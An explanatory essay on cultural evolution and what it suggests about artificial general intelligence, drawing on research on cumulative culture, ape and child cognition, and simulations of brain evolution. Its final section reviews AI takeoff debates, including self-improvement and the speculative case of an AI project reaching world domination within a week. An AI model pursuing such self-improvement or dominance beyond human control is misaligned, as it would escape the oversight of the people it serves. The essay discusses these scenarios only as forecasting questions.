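# Cultural evolution as a model for the development of artificial general intelligence

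## What cultural evolution is, and the claim about machine intelligence

Cultural evolution is change in the information that people, and some other animals, learn from one another. Biologists and anthropologists developed the modern theory of it in the late twentieth century. Its main thesis about humans is that people can do so much because they inherit, besides their genes, skills and knowledge that they didn't have to work out from scratch. Some researchers have applied this thesis to artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that human ability came from a population of learners who copied and corrected one another over thousands of generations, so machine intelligence of the same breadth should also come from many systems and many people. Others reply that a single trained system can do what humans needed a civilisation to do. Much of the dispute depends on how a few terms are defined.

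### Variation, transmission, selection

*Machine Culture*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives a common definition of culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation or similar means. Acquiring information this way is called social learning. In individual learning, which biologists often call "asocial" learning, a creature learns through its own trial and error and reasoning.

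The bicycle is a good everyday example, and Derex (2022) summarizes its history in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*. Its ancestor, the draisienne, had two wheels and no pedals, so riders pushed it along with their feet. Makers then added pedals and cranks to the front wheel. A bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the crank, so they enlarged it until the machine became dangerously unstable. The chain drive solved that problem because the bicycle's speed no longer depended on the size of its wheel.

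Variation here is the difference between one maker's machine and another's, whether deliberate or accidental. Transmission happens when makers learn the design from earlier machines and from each other. Selection happens when riders and makers keep some designs and drop others. This selection need not favour what is good for the people doing the copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives the example of nineteenth-century Italian women, whose families shrank from about five children to two. Genetic selection can hardly have favoured that change. The preference for small families spread because women learned it from peers and from their mothers' generation.

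Cumulative culture requires behaviours to improve as well as spread. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) reviewed how researchers use the term and found four core requirements: a behaviour or its product changes, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the ratchet effect, after the toothed device that turns only one way. Fashions in first names don't meet the third requirement because the changes don't improve performance. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat improves on the habit, so it doesn't meet the fourth.

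Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this until the chain had five "generations". These chains ended up with shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that flew the same journey repeatedly.

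Many writers therefore add a stricter test, that the product must exceed what any individual could invent alone. The stricter sense is the one that matters for AI, since nobody doubts that engineers can improve machines step by step. It is also contested. Some scholars of culture think one person could reconstruct most traditions unaided, and some evolutionary psychologists attribute complex human behaviour mainly to genes and individual cognition, with culture playing only a small role.

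### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that a population, rather than any one individual, invented the bicycle. They describe a population of connected learners as a collective brain that innovates and stores knowledge. In their view, it doesn't need a heroic genius to innovate, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron.

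Muthukrishna and Henrich name three sources of new ideas. The first is luck. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when he accidentally brought rubber into contact with a hot stove, though he recognised what he had because he already knew the rubber trade's problems. The second is recombination, in which one person combines ideas that had been separate. The third is small improvement, as with the incandescent lightbulb, which at least 22 people had made before Edison and Swan. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they picked these examples and know of no systematic count of how often luck or recombination leads to an invention.

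How fast a collective brain innovates depends, in their scheme, on how many people learners can reach, how faithfully they copy, and how much they vary. Fidelity matters because a typical copy is worse than the original, a shortfall called transmission loss. A group makes up for this loss only if a learner occasionally matches or beats the best performer of the previous generation.

More of each is not always better. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a small model of specialisation in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*. Each person has a brain of capacity *b*, and there are *M* fields of knowledge. Someone who learns a single field reaches skill *b* in it, while someone who learns them all reaches only *b*/*M* in each. Specialists collectively know more, but two specialists with no field in common can barely work together. The whole trade-off follows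 from the limit on *b*, so that limit matters when applying the model to machines.

The older, more familiar rival view of invention is that complex ideas arise when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Muthukrishna and Henrich quote this description from the psychologist Steven Pinker.

### Why copying can beat invention

Someone who copies others risks learning something wrong or out of date. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) ran a computer tournament to find out when copying is worthwhile. Agents could learn 100 behaviours, each with its own payoff, and the payoffs could change without notice. In each round an agent could discover a new behaviour at random, observe what another agent was doing, or perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. Discovering and observing each took one turn, but only observing was prone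 to error.

Rendell and colleagues found that the best of the 104 strategies people submitted did nearly all their learning by observation. Agents mostly perform the best behaviour they know, which unintentionally filters the information available to copiers. A copier therefore draws from other agents' best finds, while an innovator draws from the whole range of behaviours, most of which yield little.

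*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tournament in which agents could spend a turn improving a behaviour they already knew. Other agents could then copy the improved version with a single observation. All agents did better in a population with a history of improvement, but those who made the improvements generally did not benefit from doing so. The winning entry improved behaviours only under restricted conditions and stopped once it judged that the level around it was high. At that stage, a very crude rule of copying once and then repeating that behaviour for life did well. Meanwhile, the variety of behaviours in the population collapsed. The collapse may be more severe than in real societies because the simulation left out recombination, which might have kept some variety alive. Even with recombination, though,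 a population made up entirely of copiers would soon have nothing new to copy.

### Fixed problems and open-ended ones

In both tournaments, the list of possible behaviours was fixed from the start. Many models of cultural evolution similarly treat culture as a search for the best solution to a fixed problem. The pigeons faced such a problem, because the shortest route home is a straight line.

Derex distinguishes this process, which makes improvements within a given set of physical effects, from the recruitment of new effects. He calls the first Type I and the second Type II, and he credits Type II with the open-ended character of human culture. Suppose chimpanzees sharpen sticks into spears by biting them. Passing on and refining better ways of biting would be Type I, and it would make the spears sharper only up to a point, because teeth crush and dampen the fibres. Switching to a stone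 flake would be Type II, because it uses a new effect, the cutting power of a hard edge. In the development of the bicycle, larger front wheels were Type I and the chain drive was Type II.

Modellers have mostly studied one process or the other. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, complain that models of the open-ended kind come close to assuming their result: let a society keep generating and adopting new traits faster than it loses them, and growth without end follows. Their own model writes a culture as a string of 0s and 1s and the problems facing it as a second string. The fit between the two is

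fit = 1 − (single edits needed to turn one string into the other) ÷ (length of the longer string).

If a culture is the string 1000 and its problems are the string 1010, one of the four digits must change, so the culture's fit is 0.75. Both strings can change, lengthen or shrink. Longer problem strings offer more resources to a culture that fits them, and those resources allow further change. Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Open-ended growth was rare and appeared only where culture and problems evolved together. The simulation cannot show how rare such growth is in the world, but the result is evidence against assuming that culture accumulates automatically once copying is good enough. It also suggests some caution about evidence from AI. Success at a board game is weak evidence about success at science, because a board game has fixed rules and a fixed aim and science has neither.

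### Networks, weights and AGI

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers that represent a sentence or a board position, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces numbers that represent a guess at the next word or a choice of move. The multipliers are called weights, and a large network has many billions of them.

Training sets a network's weights, which start out more or less random. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and changes them all slightly. It repeats this with other examples an enormous number of times, after which the network usually does well on cases that were not in its training data. The target may come from people, as when a network learns to predict the next word in human writing; a network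 trained this way on text is called a language model. The feedback may instead be a score, such as a win or a loss, in which case the training is called reinforcement learning. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser.

Once training stops, a network's weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly. The copy has everything the original had, whereas an apprentice bicycle-maker needs years to learn what the master knows and never learns quite all of it. But a network trained on human writing is not a copy of the writers, and how much of their skill it acquires is an open question in each case.

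Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some definitions require it to perform as well as an ordinary worker, others require it to match an expert, and some are based on how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. A forecast of AGI is hard to assess unless its author specifies which definition they are using.

### Three claims that run together

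Writers who bring culture into the discussion of AI tend to make one of three claims, and often slide between them.

1. Human generality is a product of culture. People can turn their minds to almost anything because of what they learn from others. (The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for such learning, is one version.)
2. General machine intelligence will arise through a similar process, in a population of systems and people that vary, copy and select.
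3. Intelligence belongs to a civilisation and not to its members. The AI researcher François Chollet came close to this in an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

The first claim is about the history of one species, the second is a forecast, and the third is about where intelligence resides. The second and third could be false even if the first is entirely true.

The third confuses where an ability came from with who has it. A woman who learned arithmetic and navigation from her society can still add and steer by the stars after being shipwrecked alone. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that collective brains make the individual brains within them more innovative, which would make little sense if individuals had no intelligence of their own. The confusion is an old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Spencer argued in the nineteenth century that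 great men matter little to history, since a society must make the great man before he can remake it. William James replied in 1880 that social change needs both the individual who originates and the surroundings that adopt or reject what he offers. James seems right, because people shaped by their society can still change it.

The second claim fails if machines can reach generality through a different process or a shortcut through the same one. A network trained on the written record may absorb in one training run much of what people passed down bit by bit over centuries. Human culture would then explain the network's abilities, but no population of machines would have had to evolve anything. People needed a population because each person lives briefly, remembers little and copies others inaccurately. How far machines share these limits is an empirical question that human history cannot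 settle.

Individual intelligence matters even in human cultural evolution. Muthukrishna remarked in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) that "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." But in the simulation of brain evolution that he and Henrich describe in their paper, "smart ancestors" are among the conditions for cumulative culture, because somebody had to be good at learning alone before there was much worth copying.

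### Two views, and how to test them

The civilisational view is that machine intelligence is best explained and forecast as a process across many systems and people. In its strongest form, any trained system is a sample of what a population has accumulated, and it depends on that population for its data, tests and next problems. Progress would therefore follow the size, connections and variety of the whole population, and a system cut off from the rest would stall. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development expects that competition among "superminds" (groups of humans and AI systems working together) will shape human progress. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, treat AI as a cultural and social technology rather than a humanlike mind, and Evans has made a related argument with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera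 y Arcas.

The individual view holds that the abilities of a single trained system matter most. In its strongest form, it treats culture as a way to compensate for human limits. Humans live short lives, remember little and lose information when they speak, so they had to share the work of thinking among millions of people. A system that can take in a library, run for as long as it has power and copy itself without error has much less need to do this. On this view, a population of copies adds speed more than ability.

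Both sides can accept the same history of the bicycle, but they disagree about what a population contributes once the learners are machines. That has to be examined case by case, asking each time what the learners copy, what they lose in copying, where variation comes from, what selects among the variants, and whether the result exceeds what one learner could reach alone.

For the pigeons, most of the answers are fairly clear. A naive bird copies a route but loses some of it. Variation comes from the birds' own wandering and from pairing an experienced bird with a novice, and the improvement is a shorter route. The last question, about what a bird could achieve alone, is harder. The chains found shorter routes than lone birds that flew repeatedly, but a lone bird with unlimited flights might have done as well. A fair test therefore gives the single learner as many trials, or as much computing,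 as the whole population had in total.

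## Humans and chimpanzees: how much of the difference is culture

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and since then only humans have developed farming, algebra and shipbuilding. The general intelligence hypothesis attributes this difference to the human brain, which is roughly three times the size of a great ape's. On this view, a larger brain improves all kinds of thinking, including memory, learning and inference. The cultural intelligence hypothesis attributes the difference mainly to skills for learning from other people, which appear early in childhood and through which a child acquires most of its other abilities.

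If humans simply have more general intelligence than chimpanzees, a child who can walk and talk but has had no schooling should beat a chimpanzee by a similar margin at everything. If the cultural hypothesis is right, the child should be well ahead in dealing with people but about level in dealing with objects.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and the children came from a medium-sized German city. The tasks took each participant three to five hours in total, spread over several days.

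Ten tasks concerned the physical world. Participants had to keep track of a reward after the experimenter moved it, judge which of two quantities was larger, or infer from a noise where food was hidden. The other six tasks were social and included following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying and failing to do, and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The average percentages of correct responses were as follows.

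| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (reading others' goals and perceptions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

This is very close to what the cultural hypothesis predicts, but the results varied considerably between tasks. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, by 24, 15 and 10 percentage points. The two groups' causality averages were level only because of the fourth task, using a stick to reach a reward, at which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children succeeded. Each participant had one attempt at it. Without that task, the children would average about 80% on causality and the chimpanzees about 63%. Herrmann and colleagues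 acknowledge that the children did better at causal judgements, and suggest that humans may instead be distinctive in understanding hidden causes generally, including other people's thoughts.

The social gap also depends heavily on the social learning scale, which consisted of three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still large.

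Guessing makes the two halves of the battery hard to compare. A participant could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones, so an animal that understood nothing would still score many physical points, and real differences in ability would look smaller. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the great apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If the battery barely separates a macaque from a chimpanzee, it may also miss a general difference between a chimpanzee and a child. The tie on physical tasks is therefore weak evidence that no such difference exists.

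Humans designed and ran the tests, so the children, unlike the apes, were dealing with their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant effect of the partner's species. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain their low scores.

The children's upbringing is a harder problem, because they had been talking for about a year and adults had been pointing things out to them for even longer. The study can therefore show that toddlers are better at social tasks, but not that the advantage is inborn. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a recent proposal by Kliesch that traces the difference to the first year of life. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore alone. A human baby is alert long before it is mobile, so it spends months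 watching its caregivers, and the habit persists. If Kliesch is right, part of the toddlers' advantage comes from slow motor development rather than an inborn skill for learning from others.

A comparison at a single age also does not test the boldest part of the hypothesis, that early social skills produce the later physical and mathematical ones. Herrmann and colleagues cite one suggestive finding, that young children and great apes prefer the same ways of orienting themselves in space, while older children follow the conventions of their own culture.

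### How culture could have enlarged the brain

Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth difficult, so their evolution needs an explanation. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that brains grew because they store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. They tested the logic of this idea in a simulation.

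The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount of useful knowledge *a*, which can't exceed *b*. It inherits its brain size, its tendency to learn from others, its tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and its skill at choosing knowledgeable adults. At first everyone has a small brain, knows nothing and never learns from others. Each generation goes through four stages.

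1. **Birth.** Groups that know more can support more members. A group whose members average 4 units of knowledge has room for about 50. Within a group, knowledgeable individuals may have more offspring, to a degree that the modellers set. Offspring inherit their parent's traits with occasional mutations.
2. **Learning.** The young learn either alone or from their parent. A second round follows, in which they may learn alone again or copy another adult, and they keep the result only if it improves on the first.
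3. **Migration.** One individual in ten moves to another group and takes its knowledge along.
4. **Selection.** Some die before reproducing. An individual with no knowledge dies with probability *b*²/10,000, which is 1% for a brain of size 10, 25% for size 50 and certain death for size 100. Knowledge lowers this risk.

The learning stage is the heart of the model. The average results are

learning alone = ζ × own brain size

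copying = τ × the other individual's knowledge,

where ζ (zeta) measures how well individuals learn alone and τ (tau) how faithfully they copy. A τ of 0.9 means a transmission loss of 10%. Suppose a youngster has a brain of size 10 and ζ is 0.5. Alone, it will typically reach 5. If its parent knows 8 units and τ is 0.9, copying yields 7.2 and is the better choice. If the parent knows only 4, copying yields 3.6 and the youngster should work things out for itself. Actual results scatter around these averages, so a copier occasionally surpasses the adult it learned from.

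Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years of human evolution. Under some settings, a feedback loop developed in which larger brains held more knowledge, more knowledge supported larger groups, and larger groups gave copiers more to learn, which favoured larger brains and a longer youth. The researchers counted a population as having cumulative culture when an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge by learning alone. This is the strict sense of the term, though the lone learner has one lifetime to learn rather than the combined trials of the whole population.

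### Why so few species take off

Most simulated species never developed cumulative culture, which required extremely faithful copying. If a species started out with widespread copying, cumulative culture could appear under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity (τ) exceeded about 0.85. But τ had to be close to 1 in the more realistic case where individuals started out learning alone.

Copying is useless when nobody knows much. The first copiers do worse than those who learn alone, so selection removes the tendency to copy before there is enough knowledge to make it worthwhile. A species can get past this stage if it has the "smart ancestors" that Muthukrishna and Henrich mention. But if individuals are too good at learning alone, copying offers little advantage and doesn't spread.

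The environment must also reward knowledge enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain, and reproduction can't be too unequal. When the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, the simulation favoured large-brained solitary learners, because a youngster whose brain is bigger than anyone else's can't fill it by copying. The population then lost the variation it needed to switch to social learning, and often died out. All these conditions have to hold together, which would explain why many animals have some social learning but few have much cumulative culture. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a separate modelling study, by Denton and colleagues, that also attributes the rarity of cumulative culture to several barriers.

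The simulation's fit with real primates is mixed. Among simulated species that rely on social learning, brain size and group size correlate at 0.72, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 in real primates. Brain size correlates with the length of the extended juvenile period at only 0.17. The figure for real primates is 0.61, but it uses the juvenile period, which is not quite the same measure. Muthukrishna and colleagues intended only a qualitative comparison. Their simulation represents all knowledge as one number, so individuals cannot combine two ideas, and it holds the accuracy of copying constant, although in reality accuracy would evolve too.

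Still, the model shows a flaw in asking what share of human intelligence is cultural. In the model, a bigger brain is always better at learning alone, even if copying drove its growth. Human reasoning could therefore be largely inborn today and still owe its existence to the culture of earlier generations. A little evidence for this comes from orangutans. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the sociable Sumatran species with the more solitary Bornean one in zoos, where both live in similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as one would expect if opportunities for social learning had also selected for individual ability. But with only two species compared, some other difference between them could be responsible.

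### Heyes: imitation as something children learn

Herrmann and colleagues attribute social learning skills to genetic evolution. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks children instead learn imitation and similar skills from the people around them, much as they learn to read. She calls these skills "cognitive gadgets".

To copy a raised eyebrow, a child must turn the sight of someone else's face into a movement of muscles that it can't see. This difficulty makes it plausible that the ability to imitate is inborn. In Heyes's account, which *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* summarises, the child instead learns to imitate by ordinary association. It sees its own hand whenever it moves its hand, so the sight becomes linked to the movement. To link the sight of a facial expression to the movement that makes it, the child needs help, such as a mirror or an adult who smiles back when it smiles.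 After enough of these pairings, seeing the expression is enough to prompt the movement.

Heyes accepts that genes matter. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes a "genetic starter kit" that makes humans more tolerant of one another, more attentive to other people, and better at forming associations and controlling their impulses. These traits help with every kind of social learning and aren't specific to imitation or teaching. A learned capacity for imitation should vary with a child's experience, whereas a genetically inherited one would need little relevant experience to develop. A learned capacity could also improve within a few generations, while an inherited one could improve only as fast as genes change. A community could lose the learned capacity if its adults stopped providing the right experience.

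Existing evidence doesn't clearly favour a genetic or a cultural explanation. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* reports a real species difference, but the chimpanzees could have failed because they lacked the genes or because they lacked the training. Human infants will copy a pointless tap on a box before opening it, which many researchers take as a sign of an adaptation for culture. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* objects that most such research shows how readily people copy but doesn't directly identify a cognitive adaptation behind the copying.

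According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, Heyes holds that cultural evolution can change how the mind works as well as what people know. But in her account, culture also depends on attention, association and self-control, which are useful for learning both alone and from others.

### Technical reasoning

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud place much more weight on the individual. In *The elephant in the room* (2020), they argue that technology accumulates because humans can reason about physical objects, such as what a hard edge will do to a softer material or how a longer handle changes a blow. They call this technical reasoning. According to *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit*, they hold that social learning only "catalyzes" this reasoning. Watching a toolmaker gives people material to reason about, but they must reason to understand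 the technique and improve it.

In an experiment by Derex and colleagues in Lille, participants slid weights along a wheel's spokes to make it roll faster down a track. Each participant saw some of the previous person's attempts and how well they had worked. The wheels got faster over successive participants, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes that a technology can improve without accurate causal understanding, so long as people copy what succeeds. However, a partial replication by Osiurak's group in Lyon found that understanding grew as the wheels improved.

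A third version, in Gothenburg, raises doubts about how much the wheel experiment can show. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports that participants tended to place the weights sensibly, which suggests they already had some grasp of the problem. The chains then eliminated the poorer arrangements from a fixed set. Nobody had to invent a wheel or think of using weights. The Lille result therefore shows that copying can refine a device that people don't fully understand, but not that a technology could arise that way.

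Brain imaging suggests that the two sides have drawn too sharp a line between copying and reasoning. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* reports that people use brain areas associated with technical reasoning while watching others make tools or teach toolmaking. This activity doesn't prove that learners depend on those areas, but it would be expected if copying a technique involved working out how it functions. Critics who accept much of Osiurak and Reynaud's case object that other animals also show some technical reasoning, and that the account neglects language. Both objections seem fair. Technical reasoning may be necessary for advanced technology without being what sets humans apart.

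### What other animals can copy

Two experiments published in 2024 make it hard to maintain the long-standing claim that only humans learn from others things they could never have discovered alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a puzzle box that bees had to open in two steps, the first of which earned no reward. Bees left to themselves didn't solve it, and the experimenters had to temporarily reward the first step to train the demonstrators. Yet about a third of the naive bees that watched a trained demonstrator learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

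Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found much the same in chimpanzees, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024). Two groups totaling 66 chimpanzees had a puzzle box and everything they needed to operate it for three months, but none succeeded. The experimenters then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

Failing for three months does not show that an animal could never succeed in its lifetime. But if a lone animal really could not develop these skills, then bees and chimpanzees can acquire and spread such skills but lack a source of them. In both experiments, humans supplied the innovation. That fits the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which copying is beneficial only after capable individuals have produced something to copy. It also counts against explaining the difference between humans and chimpanzees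 by social learning alone.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways in which offspring acquire traits without genetic change. These are epigenetic inheritance, in which chemical marks that affect gene activity pass between generations, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its young. They find faithful transmission and cumulative change outside humans too, so neither can explain what is special about human culture. After considering seven other possible explanations, they conclude that human culture is special because it is open-ended. It seems able to keep accumulating changes without limit, whereas the other systems accumulate them up to a point and then stop.

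Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex, and leafcutter ants, whose new queens carry a mouthful of their mother's fungus to start a colony. Over millions of years that fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. But a queen who carries fungus hasn't learned anything from her mother, so the ants show inheritance outside the genome, which is hardly culture as most researchers define it. The whales, and the homing pigeons whose routes grew shorter over successive pairings, are better examples of culture.

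Morgan suggests that the way animals think limits their cultures. Cooking breakfast involves getting out the pots, combining the ingredients in the right order, heating them and serving the result, and each of these goals has its own steps. Humans can keep nesting goals in this way, while other animals may struggle to imagine long sequences or subgoals. If so, the bees' two-step box is near the low end of a range of complexity, and nobody has found the upper limit for humans. This is still a hypothesis about cognition, and calling culture open-ended doesn't explain why it is. Even a population that could represent any sequence might stop finding useful ones, as most of the simulated societies in Winters and Charbonneau (2026) did when they ran out of resources.

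### What culture supplies and what a person brings

Culture accounts for most of what a human adult can do and a chimpanzee can't. Nobody invents a language, a number system and iron smelting in one lifetime. Herrmann and colleagues say that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Learning also changes abilities that humans share with apes. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* lists causal understanding, spatial memory and tool use among the capacities that culturally acquired skills transform. An adult's score on a reasoning test therefore reflects both the person's brain and what other people have taught them.

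Culture can't explain why humans are able to use it. The chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with people, yet they solved only 10% of the social learning problems. A learner must already have certain abilities, most likely attention to other people, a good memory, self-control, some grasp of physical causes and the ability to nest one goal inside another. Only the first is specifically social; the others would also help someone facing a new problem with nobody to copy.

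How far each of these is inborn remains uncertain, because every person psychologists have tested grew up among other people. AI forecasters draw opposite conclusions from the comparison with chimpanzees, but the comparison rules out explaining human general intelligence by a bigger brain alone or by a culture that could have made any animal intelligent.

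## What the human case predicts about the arrival of general AI

Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have built an industrial economy. Some forecasters infer that a modest improvement to an AI system could likewise make it vastly more capable. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff", and they disagree about how sudden it will be and whether it will happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Growth could speed up everywhere without any single developer getting far ahead.

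### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about both issues in a series of blog posts in 2008 and again in person in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the two exchanges. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.)

Yudkowsky notes that human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same areas, though some are larger in humans, and he thinks five million years was too short for much complicated new machinery to evolve. Yet only humans do science. He concludes that a small change in the design of a mind can have a huge effect, and that AI researchers may find such a change.

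He doesn't claim to know what the change was. One of his guesses is a cascade. In this account, apes that got better at modelling one another also got better at modelling themselves. That made language possible, and language led to politics and rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. No single step had to be large. He also suggests that thinking may have a critical threshold, and elsewhere in the debate he describes how one worked in the first nuclear reactor.

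When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and can't sustain itself if *k* is below 1. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team reached *k* = 1.0006. At that value the reaction doubles after about 1,155 generations of splitting, which took two minutes in Fermi's reactor. At *k* = 0.9994, about 0.1% lower, the same number of generations would have halved it. The corresponding number for an AI that works on its own design would be how many further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact, since neutrons repeat the same event while a designer has to find something new each time.

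In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem as one of investment. He asked how much of a gain in capability a mind can reinvest in becoming more capable still, and whether the process dies out or grows explosively. He proposed that each side write down the returns it expects, so that historical evidence could prove those expectations wrong. In *New report*, his outline of the paper, he attributes most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and the much earlier *Australopithecus* to better mental "software". He thinks brains tripled in size because better wiring had made additional brain tissue more valuable, so he doesn't treat the tripling as a formula for how intelligence grows with brain size.

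Another question in the outline is how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual humans being smarter, and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge. This matters because an AI trained on what people have written has already received much of the one-time gain, so only the part of the gap that comes from individual intelligence would be a reason to expect another jump.

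Yudkowsky never offered the chimpanzee comparison as proof. In *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a discussion of one of his 2008 posts, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky concedes that the arrival of AI won't be like the arrival of human intelligence. He says the analogy is meant to counter people's habit of dismissing whatever sounds absurd.

Hanson agrees that humans left chimpanzees far behind, but he credits culture. In his view, culture does little for a species until the species has enough to support it, such as a language precise enough to convey a lesson and hands free to apply it. Culture then grows quickly. Chimpanzees never caught up because they couldn't copy what humans knew, so a much better human brain design isn't needed to explain the gap. He compares a mind to New York, which is powerful because of the thousands of useful things in it. A better-planned city built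 in the desert would attract few residents.

He is less convincing when he argues that chimpanzees are of so little use in a human economy mainly because nobody has domesticated them. Yudkowsky replied that Kanzi, an ape who grew up among people, learned a remarkable amount by watching but never became a scientist. The chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested were also used to people and still did very badly at learning from them.

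Hanson's best argument is about who benefits from a breakthrough. By his count, growth has become a hundred or more times faster on three occasions, with the appearance of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their relatives, who couldn't copy them. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but other regions could trade with it and imitate it. Each time, more information leaked to those who came later. Hanson therefore doubts that one AI project could outgrow everyone else, though he accepts that AI could make the world economy grow much faster. He guessed that to go from insignificance to world domination in a week, an AI would have to double its capability about 60 times, or once every 2.8 hours.

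Yudkowsky answered that AI projects resemble separate species, because each writes most of its own code. That was a fair description in 2011. Since then, developers have published many of their methods, and some have released their models' full weights for anyone to copy, so AI projects can share knowledge in a way that separate species could not. But developers can also keep their best work secret.

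Neither man's picture of AI fits today's systems very well. Language models depend on an immense amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected. But his example of a system rich in knowledge was Cyc, a database whose makers entered the knowledge, and he admitted that it didn't learn fast. A language model acquires its knowledge through one general learning procedure, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI would collect most of what it needed from the internet. Hanson's emphasis on culture also doesn't imply that progress will be gradual, since he thinks culture has a threshold.

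### Christiano: evolution was selecting for something else

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that we can learn little about AI from the human case, because natural selection hardly favoured the abilities that civilisation needs. Richard Ngo quotes and then criticises this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

A chimpanzee's survival barely depends on designing tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Selection also acts mostly on individuals. Teaching the next generation may greatly benefit a group while doing almost nothing for the teacher, and no trait spreads because it will be useful to distant descendants. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they improved rapidly. Reproductive success may have changed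 smoothly while the ability to build a civilisation, which had been under little selection, rose sharply.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and select for usefulness throughout. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they have every reason to adopt it as soon as they find it. On this view, an AI with roughly the general ability of a chimpanzee would be worth far more than a chimpanzee, because its makers would have directed that ability towards useful work. People would see the value of AI rise year by year, rather than see a useless system suddenly become dominant.

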